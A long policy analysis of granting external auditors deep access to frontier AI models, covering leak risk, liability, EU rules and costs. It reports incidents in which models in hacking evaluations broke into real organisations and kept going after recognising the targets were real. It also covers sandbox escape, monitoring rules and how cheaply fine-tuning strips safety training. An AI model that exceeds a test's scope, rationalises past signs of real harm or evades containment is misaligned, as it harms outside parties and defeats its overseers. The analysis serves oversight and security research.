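Developers' conduct suggests that they can tolerate this risk. In the same document that describes its safeguards, Anthropic says it offers substantial rewards to outsiders who report jailbreaks that work across many requests. It also gives some users models without the usual filters, after checking that their organisations are legitimate and handle information securely. Government testers have looked for weaknesses in its safeguards too, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits them with materially improving the company's security. Since Anthropic already pays outsiders to find weaknesses in its filters, the chance that a vetted auditor might find some is a poor reason to refuse access.

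Developers' worry about leaks is partly justified, because some weaknesses can't be fixed quickly. A leaked description of a filter's weakness stops being useful to attackers once the developer fixes the filter. Some weaknesses come from the model's training and take longer to fix, and an auditor's report might describe several of these at once. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the most hazardous reports only to evaluators with strong security, which seems right. The risk of leaks is a reason to choose auditors carefully and delay publication, but a weak reason to deny auditors access.

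### The incidents of summer 2026

Until 2026, people discussing auditor access mostly assumed that problems would arise only if a person stole or leaked something. In the summer of that year, several models caused problems on their own.

The incidents involved capture-the-flag exercises, a common test of hacking ability. The evaluator gives the model a made-up network and tells it to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Evaluators often switch off the filters that block hacking requests to see what the model could do without them. The test network's isolation is then often the main thing keeping the model away from real computers.

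After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six runs. All six involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside security-testing company. Anthropic had told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, but the environment had a live connection. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies that neither had noticed. The earliest incident was in April.

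In four of the runs, the made-up target's name matched a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public code registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

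The models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised this in all four runs and kept going. Mythos 5 considered the possibility early on, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The research model stopped. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning a fault in the model's aims or values. By 31 August, it was blaming poor operational security and two alignment problems, including "motivated reasoning", according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. The later account fits the evidence better, because a false statement in the prompt can't fully explain why a model continued after working out that the statement was false.

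Irregular told OpenAI, another of its clients, on 29 July that the same kind of mistake had affected a test of OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI (2026). A made-up target again shared its name with a real website, and a model broke into the website. In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured a test, according to a news article republished by Rep. Lieu's office. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* identifies the company as Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, and quotes its spokesperson, who traced Meta's incident to the problem that Anthropic had described. The same faulty environment had therefore affected tests of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

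In a test that began on 25 July, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It told them which networks they could attack, but not what they were allowed to do on the open internet. According to OpenAI, the institute found 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. In one of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that the other developer's agent had left exposed online, a risk that arises only when an evaluator tests several companies' models side by side. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions in the institute's testing. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the institute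 found no resulting real-world harm and said the model hadn't escaped its sandbox (the sealed-off area of a computer where a test runs).

| Models | Who ran the test environment | How the models reached the internet | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | Irregular | A connection left open by mistake | Break-ins at three organisations |
| OpenAI's | Irregular | A connection left open by mistake | Break-in at one website |
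| Meta's | Irregular | A connection left open by mistake | Break-in at one outside system |
| OpenAI's and another developer's | UK AI Security Institute | Access granted on purpose | 19 events outside the permitted scope |
| OpenAI's | OpenAI | A previously unknown software flaw | Attack on Hugging Face |

### How the terms changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its search found the first suspicious transcripts. On 31 August, it lifted its pause on outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and introduced new rules for the people who run them.

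Kelly, in *Anthropic Audited 141,006 Eval Runs*, summarises the rules. (Kelly's company sells software for controlling AI agents, so it gains from alarm on this subject, but the summary is detailed.) Anthropic asks any organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to the following:

- The test runs in a sandbox with no internet access by default. The only permitted connection is to the model, and the evaluator checks this before every run.
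- Before the real test, the evaluator has the model try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision and report any way out it finds.
- The evaluator makes sure that each challenge has a solution, because a model facing an impossible task may look for one elsewhere.
- The prompt states the limits as instructions, such as "do not access the internet", instead of describing the surroundings, since a description may turn out to be false.
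- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the exercise if the model goes out of bounds.

The last rule is awkward for developers who like to keep reasoning traces private, because an evaluator can't monitor a model's reasoning without seeing it. The developer has to either share the traces or run the monitor itself. Better security here seems to require giving the auditor more access.

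OpenAI's commitments were vaguer. On 4 August, it promised to review its approach to third-party testing "in the coming weeks". The review would cover how it identifies riskier evaluations, how it decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and what it expects from evaluators on isolation, monitoring and incident reporting. Later that month, OpenAI said it would give outside testers recommended security controls for higher-risk work. This was a tightening, but OpenAI had not published binding terms.

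Both companies remained open to auditors after the incidents. They were negotiating with embedded evaluators by the autumn, and Anthropic gave METR's six employees their access less than two months after lifting the pause. The new rules also had little to do with deep access. In every incident, the model had tools, weakened safeguards and a task that called for hacking. None of the incidents required the evaluator to fine-tune the model or read its activations. A developer that cites them as a reason to withhold activations is using evidence about black-box tests to argue against a different kind of access.

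### Whether outsiders are the weak point

All three of Anthropic's incidents happened in a contractor's environment, but that doesn't show that outside firms can't be trusted with powerful models. Anthropic hasn't said how many of the 141,006 runs took place there, and if nearly all of them did, the absence of incidents elsewhere would mean very little. Anthropic also accepted that both companies could have checked the connection beforehand, watched the logs in real time and read the transcripts more carefully.

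The most serious failure of the summer happened during an evaluation that OpenAI was running itself. Its models got out of the test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw and attacked Hugging Face, whereas the models in Irregular's environment used a connection that someone had left open. A week after disclosing the attack, OpenAI (2026) was still working with outside advisers to confirm what the models had done in its own network and in Hugging Face's. A developer that kept every auditor out would still have to run hacking tests on its models, and its staff can make the same mistakes as a contractor's.

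Outsiders weren't always slower to notice incidents. The UK institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after its test began, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. Anthropic and Irregular took about three months to notice their earliest incident.

Testing inside the developer still has some advantages. A developer can require its own teams to use expensive monitoring. OpenAI now does this for any evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power used to run the model. If the monitor raises an alarm and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A small auditor might not be able to afford this. Information also passes more slowly between organisations. The UK institute noticed the problem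 on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August that its models were involved.

Outside firms can be hard to check as well. Irregular said in August that it had no active issues, although its audit was still going on, and promised a white paper on secure testing. A critic quoted by The Record complained that an outside reader couldn't verify anything in the statement. The same complaint applies to developers who want auditors to trust their word about a model.

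### What the Frontier Model Forum and RUSI recommend

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of AI developers, so its advice is a good guide to what they will accept. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that auditors should receive only the information they need, and that access arrangements should protect training data and weights. It also says that auditors should prove they can handle sensitive material before they receive any. The Forum asks for particularly good security from auditors who test models with fewer safeguards than the released version.

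These principles are reasonable, but they let the developer decide what the minimum is and whether an auditor is ready. A developer that didn't want an audit could set the standard just above whatever the auditor had achieved. Hurel and colleagues, writing for RUSI, a British defence think tank, propose a partial remedy in which developers and evaluators agree on joint security standards and the evaluator's security is assessed before access begins. If an auditor had passed that assessment, a developer that still refused access would have to give another reason.

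RUSI's other recommendations are more detailed than the Forum's, and most are standard security practice. To prevent theft, it suggests environments from which nobody can export data, logs of each session, and screening of the auditor's staff. It also suggests hardware keys and accounts that expire automatically, which would make stolen logins less useful. To address leaked weaknesses, it recommends isolated environments for fine-tuning, time limits on red-teaming access, and agreements on how to disclose a flaw. Auditors would have to tell the developer about a dangerous ability within a fixed number of hours, and would get legal protection for good-faith research. RUSI makes developers responsible for the technical controls and, in most cases, makes both sides jointly responsible for procedures and contracts.

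Neither document prepared anyone for the incidents of summer 2026. A year earlier, the Forum had listed secure testing environments for dangerous capabilities among the things the field still had to develop. RUSI's report, published in May 2026, two months before the incidents came to light, deliberately concentrated on harm that people cause through malice or carelessness. It mentioned misbehaving models as a separate category that could add to the other risks. Several of its controls would still have helped, especially joint security standards and a duty to report incidents. But the framework treats the model mainly as something to protect from people, and in a hacking test people also need protection from the model.

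### When the audit stays inside the developer's systems

A developer can greatly reduce the risk of stolen weights by running the whole audit on its own protected servers, releasing only agreed results, and limiting the size of those results. The remaining risk is mostly what the developer already faces by having the weights, plus the chance that someone misuses an auditor's login.

A model's weaknesses are harder to keep from leaking because, like design secrets, they are small enough for an auditor to remember. The developer could show the auditor only how often the attacks succeeded, but the auditor wrote the attacks and would learn from the success rate which approach worked. Keeping everything in-house would at least prevent a careless auditor from leaving jailbreaks on an unprotected laptop.

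Protection against a model that acts outside its test depends almost entirely on limiting its network access. If a program in a trusted execution environment has an internet connection, encryption won't stop it from using that connection to attack someone. Secrecy could make this worse, because the developer can't monitor a test it isn't allowed to see. The developer and auditor would have to include a monitor in the program they approve, which would run alongside the model and could end the test without revealing the auditor's questions.

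The risk also depends on where the test runs. Anthropic ran the evaluations in its review on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. A developer that ran a hacking test in-house without this separation would protect its weights from the auditor but put a model with weakened safeguards closer to those weights.

Many audits that use deep access avoid this problem because they only need the model to produce text. An auditor can fine-tune the lock model and read its activations without giving it a web browser or a command line. Without tools or a network connection, the model has no obvious way to attack anyone during the test. The risk that a model will act on real systems is a good reason for care with hacking tests and other work where the model uses tools. But developers were already letting outsiders run those tests, often with the safeguards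 off, while refusing them access to activations.

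## Dangerous fine-tuned versions and who is liable for them

An audit of the lock model might produce a version that teaches lock-picking to anyone who asks. With a real frontier model, the subject might be viruses or attacks on computer networks, and the fine-tuned version could be more dangerous than anything the developer would sell. A developer might not want such a version to exist, and might worry about who would be liable if it caused harm.

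Auditors want dangerous versions of a model because these show the worst case. A model's refusals show little about what a thief could do with stolen weights, since the thief could train the refusals away. An auditor can do the same and then test the model's abilities. The auditor can also train the model in a hazardous field, as a determined criminal might. Removing refusals shows what the model already knows, while training it in a hazardous field could add knowledge it never had. Developers already make "helpful-only" versions without refusals for their own tests, so training in new hazardous skills is the more unusual step.

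### How easily safety training comes off

A small amount of fine-tuning can undo much of a model's safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's commercial service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of harmful examples for less than a dollar. The model then complied with nearly any harmful request. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safety training, but less. The experiment required only an ordinary customer's access, and the weights stayed on OpenAI's servers.

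Safeguards were still easy to remove in 2026. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) aimed in *TamperBench* to standardise tests of how well models resist tampering. They removed the safeguards from all 21 popular open-weight models they tested, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. *Safety Anchor* (2026) studied defences for companies that sell fine-tuning, and found that some failed after five passes through the training data. The defence it proposed lasted all 50 passes, though its inventors ran that test themselves.

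Fine-tuning can also have unintended effects. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes a model that learned to give insecure coding advice and later produced unsafe instructions in unrelated areas. An auditor who trains a model in one hazardous skill should therefore expect it to misbehave in other ways too, and keep it away from real systems even if the skill seems harmless.

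A thief who has stolen the original weights can remove refusals cheaply, and so hardly needs the auditor's version. It would be more valuable to the thief if it had learned a rare skill, because teaching one takes expertise, data and money.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The best public example of this kind of training comes from a developer, OpenAI. In August 2025, it was preparing to release the weights of gpt-oss, which would let anyone fine-tune the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how OpenAI first made the most dangerous versions of the model it could. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

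The researchers trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to refuse almost no unsafe requests, while keeping its general ability intact. They then trained one version in biology, including practice at searching the web, and another in hacking, using 264 capture-the-flag challenges. They compared the results with open-weight models from three other companies and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", its threshold for abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

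| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals before fine-tuning | Common on one test, about creating biological threats | None |
| Effect of fine-tuning | Large gains on many tests | A slight gain, within the margin of error |
| Comparison with o3 on OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | No better on any test |
| Remaining weakness | Worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Solved none of the simulated networks without hints |

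The model scored zero on the biological threats test before fine-tuning because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above 20%, a rough score for human experts. An auditor who couldn't get past the refusals would have learned almost nothing about what the model knew.

The study also suggests that an auditor can sometimes manage without fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and to the browsing tool, so an auditor with access to a helpful-only version and the web could have found much of the same ability. In hacking, there were no refusals to remove, and the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches too soon. But OpenAI had to try specialist training before anyone could be sure it would add so little.

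OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological risk from existing open models but didn't significantly advance open models' capabilities. This finding contributed to its decision to release the weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training dataset was fairly small and their tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might do more. They also expected that even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued at a similar pace. The result therefore gives developers little reassurance about allowing the same experiment on a stronger model today.

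### Why outsiders reviewed the work

OpenAI asked outside assessors to review this experiment instead of repeating it, because of the computing power and expertise it required. Over several weeks, OpenAI showed them records of the test runs and details of the training, and collected their recommendations. It adopted some of them, changing the final training process, and published its reasons for rejecting the others. OpenAI and SecureBio also ran the fine-tuned biology version through four of SecureBio's tests, where on average it performed about as well as o3.

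Under this arrangement, only the developer holds the dangerous version, but outsiders have a say in how it is made and tested. They still have to trust the developer to train it competently, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that reviewing methods can't catch mistakes in implementation. A developer that wants to release a model also has a reason to stop training once the results look reassuring, and a reviewer may find it hard to tell whether more effort would have changed them.

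OpenAI didn't release the fine-tuned versions, and it published only a general description of the training to avoid helping attackers. But it has let outsiders use other versions that don't refuse requests. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it invited a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and judge how much it would help a novice. The specialists had to read the model's answers to do this, so OpenAI was evidently willing to let selected outsiders see hazardous material when it thought the test was worth it.

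### How small a fine-tuned version can be

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small add-on called an adapter. In the toy model, fine-tuning lowered the weight for "Sorry" from 2.5 to 0.5. An adapter would leave the 2.5 unchanged and store the change, −2.0. Someone who stole the −2.0 without knowing the original weight couldn't calculate the model's answer.

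A weight matrix in a real model might have 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67,108,864 numbers. An adapter represents the change to this matrix as the product of two thin matrices, one 8,192 × 16 and the other 16 × 8,192, where 16 is the adapter's rank. The two thin matrices hold 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the original.

Hu and colleagues saved even more storage with GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. They reduced the file for each fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using a lower rank and adapting only some of the matrices. Running the adapted model still requires the original 350-gigabyte model.

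An adapter is much smaller than a model's full weights, so an output limit that protects the weights very well does little to stop someone stealing the adapter. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each with four matrices of the size above, and the auditor trains a rank-16 adapter for all of them. At two bytes per number, the adapter is about 210 megabytes. If each job can output one megabyte and the auditor can run 100 jobs a day, a dishonest auditor could copy out the adapter in just over two days, while a terabyte of weights would take 27 years.

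A stolen adapter is useless without the weights it was trained to modify, so a developer that keeps its weights secure has removed most of the danger. The developer can run the auditor's training on its own servers, store the adapter there and delete it after the tests without changing the original model. A trusted execution environment can make the deletion harder to fake. If the auditor changes every weight, training produces another full-size model that needs the same protection as the original.

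An auditor who supplied the training examples still has them after the adapter is deleted, and might be able to use them to fine-tune an open-weight model. That could be a reason to restrict who handles the examples, but refusing access to the closed model wouldn't stop anyone from using them this way.

### Negligence and product liability

If a fine-tuned version caused harm, the victim would probably sue for negligence. The rules vary between countries, but the victim generally has to show that someone owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. Responsibility would depend on who made the mistake, as in these invented cases.

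| What goes wrong | Who is probably at fault | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A thief takes the version from a poorly protected server belonging to the developer | Developer | It was responsible for the server |
| An auditor leaves the version's hazardous answers on an unprotected laptop | Auditor | It was responsible for the laptop |
| The version attacks an outside company because nobody checked the network connection | Both | Either could have prevented the attack |
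| The developer accidentally offers the version to customers | Developer | It controls what customers can use |

The third case resembles the break-ins that began in Irregular's test environment. In many legal systems, someone harmed by two parties' carelessness can recover full damages from either one. If one is a small non-profit auditor and the other is a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars, the victim's lawyers will concentrate on the developer. The developer could therefore have to pay for a mistake that was partly the auditor's, which is the best argument for taking this worry seriously.

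Reasonable care is hard to define in such a new field. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that companies adopting AI may make decisions now that a court later finds negligent, because the standards are unsettled. It argues that a credible audit helps protect them by showing that they followed recognised practice. Developers face a similar uncertainty, since a court might find them careless either for fine-tuning a model for dangerous abilities without proper security or for refusing a test that would have revealed the danger.

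Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. It fits an audit poorly, because the developer hasn't supplied the fine-tuned version to the public and the auditor made it dangerous on purpose. It would better fit a fine-tuned model that a company sells to customers, although legal systems differ over whether software counts as a product. Qi and colleagues gave the example of a chatbot for high-school students whose safety training has weakened without anyone noticing, and thought the resulting harm could lead to legal liability.

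### When an auditor becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documents, among other duties. Providers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks, report incidents and secure their systems. These duties would be a heavy burden for an auditor that became the provider of a version it had fine-tuned.

An auditor who fine-tunes a model is unlikely to become its provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If a developer used 10²⁶ operations to train a model with a trillion weights, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. An auditor might then train the model on 300 examples of 1,000 tokens each, ten times over. By a common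 rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token, this would take 6 × 10¹² × 3 × 10⁶ = 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. The threshold is nearly two million times that amount.

The threshold is much lower if the auditor doesn't know how much computation the developer used and can't estimate it. In that case, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*, the threshold for a model with systemic risk (the Act's term for the risks of the most capable models) is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A $5 million experiment, within the budget of the attacker that Wallace and colleagues imagined, could exceed this, since it would use about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations at $2 per hour for a GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The developer could prevent this by telling the auditor how much computation it used, but developers often keep that figure secret.

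Even a very large experiment probably wouldn't make the auditor a provider. A provider places a model on the market, and the auditor would only test its version and delete it. The rule about modifications also applies to models already on the market, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, whereas auditors often want to test a model before release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that any further development by the original provider, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model's life. It isn't clear whether an independent auditor acts on the developer's behalf, but if it does, the developer remains the provider.

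If an auditor did somehow become the provider of a modified model with systemic risk, it would have to meet all the Act's requirements for such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding and cover only the AI Act, so they don't settle who would have to compensate a victim. A developer can't reasonably cite them as a reason to prevent fine-tuning or rely on them for protection from a lawsuit.

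### Indemnities and insurance

A developer and an auditor can agree in advance who will pay if something goes wrong, usually through an indemnity, which is a promise by one side to cover the other's losses. PLUS (2026), an association of liability insurance professionals, describes indemnification as shifting the whole loss from one wrongdoer to another.

A contract between a developer and an auditor doesn't bind a victim who never signed it. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) supports letting developers, users and intermediaries divide liability by contract, but for this reason it makes an exception for harm to outsiders. If the auditor had agreed to indemnify the developer, a victim could still sue the developer, which could then ask the auditor for the money.

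An auditor that promises to cover a developer's losses may not have enough money to do so. Suppose a court orders the developer to pay $50 million, and the auditor has $2 million of its own and an insurance policy that pays $5 million. The developer recovers at most $7 million, or 14% of the loss, and is left with at least $43 million to pay itself. Paying that $7 million would probably put the auditor out of business. The law firm Honigman's *AI insurance gap*, which is about contracts with AI companies, raises the question of what an indemnity is worth without enough insurance behind it.

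A contract clause that caps an auditor's liability at, say, $1 million may not protect the auditor from this outcome. According to ACC Docket, a magazine for companies' in-house lawyers, such caps generally don't apply to an indemnity for claims by outsiders unless the contract says so.

It would make more sense for the developer to indemnify the auditor against ordinary mistakes, since the developer has more money and owns the model. The auditor could remain responsible for deliberate misuse and breaking agreed security rules. Outsiders can't tell how common such terms are. The excerpts OpenAI has published from its contracts with auditors cover confidentiality and publication but don't mention indemnities.

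Insurance could make these promises more credible, but it is hard to get. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether, because the risks are new, poorly understood and possibly catastrophic. It describes audits as a possible source of the information insurers need. For now, though, auditors may need insurance before they can produce the evidence that would persuade insurers to cover them.

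LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead of letting them choose their own auditors. An insurer would then risk its own money on its judgement of the model, so it would have good reason to ask how dangerous a fine-tuned version could become before setting a price. Under such a law, fear of liability might lead a developer to allow more fine-tuning.

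Auditors have legal worries too. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) found that developers' promises of legal protection for researchers who report flaws might be too weak to stop legal risks from discouraging research. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports a call for more legal protection for outside evaluators. A contract that gave a small auditor unlimited liability for a frontier model would make the problem worse, and a developer that insisted on one could keep auditors away without refusing them access.

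### Whether developers have given liability as a reason

Liability for fine-tuned versions is an inferred reason, since no developer appears to have publicly given it as grounds for refusing an auditor. OpenAI's explanation for the gpt-oss review was about resources and expertise. The Frontier Model Forum discusses security, intellectual property, cost and the shortage of qualified assessors, but not liability for what an assessor's fine-tuning might produce.

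Outside commentators come close to identifying liability for fine-tuned versions as a reason developers resist. Casper and colleagues thought developers might fear legal liability arising from what an audit revealed. Harrington and Vermeulen say that leading developers withhold training data partly because of legal risks, but they don't say the same about fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators might misuse a model, but they don't say who would be liable. A company's lawyers could still be worried about fine-tuned versions but have little reason to say so publicly, because that would mean admitting how dangerous the company's model could become.

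### The versions that customers make

Developers already accept some liability risk from other people's fine-tuning. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed which models the largest American developers let customers fine-tune.

| Developer | Model the Institute treated as its frontier model | Models customers could fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
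| OpenAI | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions; o4-mini |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and several smaller models |

Google sold fine-tuning for the model that the Institute treated as Google's best. OpenAI let customers train the GPT-4.1 models on examples and o4-mini with rewards, but the Institute listed no fine-tuning for GPT-5.

A developer's lawyers could point to real differences between customers and auditors. Customers normally fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, and both Anthropic and Google had safety measures in place. An auditor may deliberately train a model to have a dangerous ability, with the developer's knowledge and on its computers. If that version later hurt someone, the developer could hardly claim it hadn't foreseen the danger.

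Customers' fine-tuned versions have many more chances to cause harm than auditors' versions do. A company might offer its version to thousands of people for months without anyone checking whether the safety training has survived. An auditor's version might exist for a few days on an isolated server, where a few specialists who know it is dangerous can test it. A developer that accepts the risk from customers' versions would need to explain why it can't accept an auditor's version under those conditions, and one possible explanation is that customers pay for fine-tuning.

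Developers that publish a model's weights take a bigger risk. The Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards on the open models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out that a developer can restrict or withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall an open one. OpenAI tested what dangerous versions of gpt-oss might do, then released the model knowing that strangers could make their own. Fear of liability didn't prevent that release, but it would be a better reason for refusing to let an auditor fine-tune a much stronger closed model, because a leak could do more harm.

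### What containment leaves unsolved

A fine-tuned version is much less likely to reach a criminal if the developer keeps the weights and the adapter on its own servers and erases the adapter after the test. The developer still has to block the version's network access during the test and limit who can query it.

Hazardous answers are harder to contain, because an auditor who reads one can remember it. An automatic grader can reduce this problem. OpenAI's biological threat test used another model to score answers against written marking guides, and an auditor could run a similar test inside the developer's systems and receive only the score. But graders make mistakes, so someone with specialist knowledge has to read at least a sample of the answers to check the scores.

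Contracts offer some protection against a careless or dishonest reader. OpenAI's published contract excerpts treat the outputs of its unreleased models as confidential, but one excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years for information that isn't a trade secret. A dangerous answer about biology might not count as a trade secret, although other laws could still forbid sharing it. A developer worried about this could add a permanent restriction on hazardous material to the contract, which would be much less drastic than banning fine-tuning.

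Privacy-preserving infrastructure can also make it harder to tell who was careless. If the auditor hides its training examples from the developer, the developer can't check whether they are more dangerous than the test requires. The developer could argue that it shouldn't be liable for data it never saw, but a victim could reply that the developer shouldn't have agreed to train a powerful model on examples it couldn't inspect. An independent specialist could review the examples before training, but the developer and auditor would still have to agree who pays if the specialist misses something. A court could use attestation to confirm which program ran, but would still have to decide who was at fault.

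## Engineering work, time and doubts about the benefit

Even a developer that trusted an auditor completely would have to do some work to let the auditor fine-tune a model or read the model's activations. OpenAI acknowledged this when it asked outsiders to review the gpt-oss experiment instead of repeating it. The work takes computing power, engineers' time and supervision, and it may delay the release. A developer might also doubt that deep access would reveal enough to justify the work.

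### What the computing costs

Suppose a model has 50 billion active parameters (the weights it uses for each token) and an auditor fine-tunes it on 50 million tokens. At six operations per weight per token, the fine-tuning takes 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10⁷) = 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. A GPU or similar chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in 37,500 seconds, or about 10 hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $21.

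These figures are illustrative assumptions, because developers seldom publish the size of their models. A model with ten times as many active parameters would cost ten times as much. A frontier model wouldn't fit on one accelerator, and splitting the work among many leaves them idle some of the time. But 50 million tokens is a generous estimate. The lock audit's 3 million tokens would take less than 40 minutes. An auditor could repeat the larger run 100 times for about $2,100.

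Reinforcement learning takes far more computation, because the model has to generate its own attempts at each task to train on. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, generates 50,000 tokens per attempt, and goes through all the tasks ten times, for a total of 8 billion tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes another six, so the run takes 3.2 × 10²¹ operations, more than 200 times as many as the earlier run. The real difference would be larger, since chips work less efficiently when they generate text. An auditor trying to match the attacker that OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, with millions of dollars to spend on computing, would need a large budget.

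Keeping a fine-tuned version available can cost much more than making it. If the auditor has changed every weight, the version needs its own accelerators throughout the testing. Sixteen of them for four weeks would cost about $21,500, a thousand times as much as the training. An adapter avoids most of this cost because it can share a copy of the original model already running for other users. The cost depends heavily on whether the developer's software can load adapters for that model.

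Black-box tests also use a lot of computing. OpenAI reports that performance in one of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests improved by up to 59% when the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Running the 50-billion-parameter model for 100 million tokens would take about 10¹⁹ operations, two-thirds as many as the fine-tuning run. A developer that supports tests on this scale can't easily cite computing costs as a reason to refuse simple fine-tuning.

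### Building a service for outsiders

People who follow the field disagree about how much engineering work fine-tuning access would take. Some think a developer may not have low-rank adaptation working for a new model until it is preparing to sell that model, and that fine-tuning without this technique could be extremely expensive. Others doubt that infrastructure is the obstacle, since developers' own safety researchers presumably fine-tune models all the time, and a few thousand examples are often enough to test an ability. The first group replies that developers may do less fine-tuning in-house than outsiders assume. Even the second group accepts that offering the fine-tuned models through an interface could add a lot of work.

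Developers can fine-tune new models, because they make helpful-only versions of them before release. But a fine-tuning service for outsiders needs much more than an employee's training script. It needs separate accounts, limits on what a job can read and return, logs, instructions, and someone to help when a job crashes. The engineers who could build it may be the same people getting the model ready for release.

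A developer could avoid most of this work by having an employee run the auditor's jobs by hand. The auditor would send its training examples, wait a day or two, and get a fine-tuned model to query. The developer would see the examples, which many auditors would dislike. For one or two auditors, this would take days of an engineer's time instead of months, but the developer couldn't do it for 20 at once. So the engineering burden is a better reason to limit how many auditors can fine-tune a model than to refuse them all.

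The burden may also shrink. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 post about outside researchers, expects developers to rely less on trusting their own employees as models become more powerful. Developers would then want fine-tuning interfaces that are safe even if a dishonest employee uses them, and could offer these to outsiders with fairly little effort. The commenter admits that developers don't yet have much incentive to build them, and that even secure interfaces might leak some secrets.

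### Supervising the auditors

External auditors need support from the developer's staff. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer may have nobody experienced in running secure audits, or its experienced staff may be too busy. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each audit and following shared standards to reduce the time spent negotiating. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a common design, in which auditors try to verify or disprove the developer's safety claims. Apollo hopes that developers and other auditors will adopt it, which would save each pair from inventing its own procedure.

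Developers have considered much closer supervision than a coordinator would provide. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic, OpenAI and evaluators discussed having a developer's employees observe embedded teams as they work, to prevent leaks of intellectual property. If one employee did this full-time for the four months of Apollo's engagement, it would cost the company $200,000, assuming the employee costs $600,000 a year. That is nearly 10,000 times the cost of the fine-tuning run. The observer would also have to know the company's technology well enough to recognise a secret, and people with that knowledge are in demand elsewhere.

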